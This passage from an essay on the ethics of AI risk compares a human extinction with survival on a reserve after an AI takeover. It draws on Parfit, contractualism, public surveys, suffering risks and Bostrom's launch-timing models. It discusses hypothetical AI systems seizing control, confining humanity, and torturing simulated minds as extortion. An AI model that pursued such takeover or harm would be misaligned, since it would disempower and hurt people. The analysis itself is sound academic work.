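For people alive today, a comfortable reserve might be nearly as good as a future under human control, but the score of 90 assumes that the AI shares its medicine. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 without it. If people in control of AI lived another 1,400 years and people on the reserve only another 40, the reserve would score 3 on length of life alone.

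Even someone who cares only about people now alive might have a use for the galaxies because, as Bostrom pointed out in 2013, a person running as software could live for as long as there were resources to run on. People left with only a small reserve would then have shorter lives, but few would regard a few million years as hardly better than death.

### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could continue for as long as the Earth is habitable, which should be at least another billion years.

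Parfit's comparison supports the idea that the death of the last 1% matters enormously, but it assumes that the survivors can rebuild. On the first view in the table, a takeover that kills nobody but confines humanity to a reserve forever is almost as great a loss as the war that kills everyone. Someone who held that view would have to prefer the war that kills 99% of people to this takeover if the survivors had more than about a one in a billion chance of rebuilding and eventually reaching the galaxies.

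Few people would accept the deaths of eight billion others on those terms. That is a serious objection to using the first view alone, though its defenders can reply that people are bad at imagining what a galaxy full of good lives would be worth. Parfit's own reasons also favor the reserve more than this comparison suggests, because the passage is about a billion years on Earth. People on a lasting reserve could have those years, though they wouldn't control what happened in them.

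### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the idea that extinction is wrong because of the future it prevents. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns 2017), she considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people. She accepts only the last two. Her argument relies on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and people who never exist can't reject anything.

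On this view, how extinction happens matters a great deal. An engineered virus wrongs everyone it kills. But suppose that people in a world run by AI gradually stop having children because they prefer to spend their time on other things, and the last of them dies contented at 110. If nobody deceived or pressured them, and the last generations didn't despair at being the last, it is hard to say who has been wronged. On the first view in the table, humanity loses the same future either way, and the virus is only slightly worse, because it also cuts short the lives of people already alive.

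Contractualism can reverse the usual ranking, so that survival without control involves a greater wrong than extinction. If AI systems drove people from their homes and confined them to a reserve, billions of people would have a complaint, but if people freely chose extinction, perhaps nobody would.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people define the words. In *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote in 2023 that people can define both "humanity" and "extinction" in many equally legitimate ways. "Extinction" can mean the process of dying out, which can hurt people, or the resulting state, in which nobody is left to be hurt. If only the process can be bad, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens.

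Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption, shared by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that merely possible people have no claim to be brought into existence because never existing can't harm them. If possible people did have such a claim, the loss of trillions of good lives would be a reason against extinction even on a theory based on people's complaints.

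Contractualism is more convincing about whether someone has acted wrongly than about which future is better. A couple wrongs no one by deciding not to have a child, but we can still think it would be a great pity if the universe contained nobody. Almost every extinction that people fear from AI involves killing, which contractualists condemn as firmly as anyone. They differ from Soares over how comforting it would be if the AI spared people.

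Counting happy lives may also miss something about how people live them. In the abstract of a paper, posted on a Queen's University page, the philosopher Owen Clifton observes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia simply by having more people. Yet failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if a utopia would have followed, and much less terrible if a dystopia would have. By the same reasoning, a crowded reserve might contain a lot of happiness and still be a poor substitute for a smaller, freer society.

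### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked members of the British and American public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

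The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The table shows the share of those answering the second question who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one, and so agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
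| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity goes on to a utopia unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855. Every increase over the standard question was statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% for the standard question and 77% for the utopia.

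Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future unless prompted to consider it. The versions with zebras and sterility fit this explanation, because both make the immediate harm to people less vivid. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more members of the public might agree with Parfit if they thought harder.

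That may be so, but half of the British participants still disagreed with him after the reminder. The reminder also covered only one side of the question, and asking people to picture the dead might have moved them the other way.

The results were very different among 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who answered the second question, 86% agreed with Parfit without prompting, and 95% did in the utopia version. People who work on these risks may therefore weigh an empty future against billions of deaths differently from most people. This supports Shulman's warning that much of the public cares about the part of a takeover that Soares considers less important.

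The experiments don't show how people would judge survival without control, because in every catastrophe that left survivors, the survivors were free to recover. Someone who sees a huge difference between a future utopia and extinction might consider survival without control nearly as good as the utopia or nearly as bad as extinction.

In newer surveys, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, violate a duty to protect future generations and cause pain to those who died. They thought a painful extinction would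 be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

Most of these people are therefore not contractualists of Finneron-Burns's kind, but they care how extinction happens. A reserve would avoid much of what they object to, since its people could preserve humanity's achievements and have descendants. It might still violate the duty to future generations, because those generations could never regain what their ancestors had lost.

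People who think extinction would be bad don't necessarily make preventing it their top priority. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### When survival is worse than extinction

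All the scores so far put extinction at the bottom, but people judge some conditions to be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients said that depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, so their answers call for caution, but some people living with terrible illnesses do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

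Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Eight billion people living on a wretched reserve might each be worse off than dead, but their combined suffering would not come near that scale for a very long time. Most of the danger involves other minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered terribly, that would be 10¹⁶, around 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

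Minds created by a superintelligence could suffer whether or not humans survived. A superintelligence might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to guide them. It might also torture simulated people to extort a rival that cared about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the first kind of suffering incidental, because it is a by-product of other goals, and calls deliberate harm agential.

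The danger to people themselves is greatest if an AI's values are almost right. Some Victorian doctors opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause improper dreams, which the doctors considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to ideas like this might keep people alive and suffering for reasons they found absurd. Sotala and Gloor think a small mistake in designing a utopia could cause much more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals would.

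An AI that cares about people slightly might keep them alive in misery, whereas an indifferent AI might kill everyone but would have little reason to make them suffer. Suppose extinction scores 0, a comfortable reserve scores 90, and a hellish one scores −900, on the assumption that torture is ten times as bad as a comfortable life is good. Survival is then better than extinction only if the chance of the hellish one is below 1 in 11. For someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, almost any chance would be too high.

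There are reasons to think the chance is small. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are usually lazy rather than evil. Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. If Nesov is right that a superintelligence would have no use for people, it would have no such reason to mistreat them. The argument is less reassuring about worker programs, which a superintelligence would have a use for, or about an AI that wanted people to live by mistaken values.

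Some precautions might reduce suffering without making extinction more likely. One proposal is to give an AI a simple fallback goal in case the attempt to teach it human values fails. Another, which Sotala and Gloor take from Yudkowsky, is to avoid building AI systems that contain a complete representation of what humans value, because a small error could reverse it and make the AI pursue whatever people most hate. But an AI without that representation might also be worse at looking after people.

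### What the chance of death changes

Leaving hellish outcomes aside, the scores for the reserve show how much the deadliness of a takeover should affect people's priorities. Let d be the chance that everyone dies after a takeover, and assume that otherwise everyone lives on the comfortable reserve. If the reserve scores R, a takeover loses

100 − (1 − d) × R

points compared with a good future under human control. The table compares Greenblatt's figure of 25% for extinction with a figure of 90%.

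| What makes a future good | Loss if d is 25% | Loss if d is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Total value, in proportion to resources used well | 100 | 100 |
| Total value, with steeply diminishing returns | 90 | 99 |
| The continuation of humanity's shared projects | 62.5 | 95 |
| How well people already alive fare | 32.5 | 91 |

Evidence that an AI would spare people makes no practical difference to the case for preventing a takeover on the first view, and only a small difference on the second. For someone concerned only with people already alive, preventing a takeover is nearly three times as valuable when d is 90% as when it is 25%. That could change how much they would give up for a slower and safer approach to AI.

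The choice between saving lives and keeping control depends more on R. The two programmes start from a 20% chance of losing control, with everyone dying in half of those cases. The first cuts the chance of losing control to 19%, which gains 0.01 × (100 − R/2) points. The second halves the chance of death after control is lost, which gains 0.05 × R points, so it is better if R is more than about 18. On the view about people already alive, the second programme gains 4.5 points and the first gains 0.55. The second is also better on the view about shared projects, while the first is better on the other two views.

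Bostrom's 2013 rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If survival on a permanent reserve counts as such a catastrophe, the rule favours preventing both extinction and disempowerment, and gives no reason to replace the first with the second. But Bostrom presents maxipok as a guide that can have exceptions, and sparing billions of people from death would be a good reason to make one.

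Many people will find more than one of these views plausible. Someone who gives equal weight to the first and last could average their scores for the reserve and get 45, which favours the programme that saves lives. But if the same person counts lives instead of points, the 10³² possible lives in the galaxies far outweigh the eight billion on Earth, which favours prevention. The answer can therefore depend on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

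Bostrom also gives a reason for keeping control that doesn't require choosing a view. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it is worth preserving their ability to correct their views and change course. People on a reserve might eventually work out how the universe ought to be used, but they couldn't act on it.

### How much risk people now alive should accept

The view on which survival matters most also makes it easiest to justify building superintelligence soon. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people 1,400 more years instead of 40, it raises life expectancy when

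(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if x is below about 97%.

Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety improves, rather than choose only between launching advanced AI now and never launching it. In these models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay if life after the launch is no better than life before it. Bostrom most favours a short pause after the system is built but before its full release, because researchers could then study the actual system. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his models don't by themselves imply a policy.

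His simplest model treats the bad outcome as universal death, but it can be extended to include survival under AI rule. Suppose a takeover is certain and has a 90% chance of killing everyone, but any survivors would live for 1,400 years on a comfortable reserve. Life expectancy is then 140 years, still more than the 40 people could expect without superintelligence. If survivors lived only 40 years each, life expectancy would be four years. Going by life expectancy alone, people should accept a takeover that is certain and would probably kill them if the AI would share its medicine with any survivors.

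Hardly anyone would accept that bargain, which suggests people care about more than the average number of years they have left. The same arithmetic would justify a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and mentions his own chances of reaching 65, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

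On the first view in the table, a 50-year pause is easy to justify. It would lose less than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a takeover by a millionth of a percentage point and didn't add other risks. But people who expect to live another 40 years could die before the pause ended and miss everything they hoped to gain from superintelligence.

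In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant defends studying the interests of existing people separately, as one part of a more complicated ethics. The participant agrees that people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may still want to wait for her grandchildren's sake. She may also want the world not to end, and that is reason enough to refuse a risk anywhere near 97%, even if she gives no weight to people who don't yet exist.
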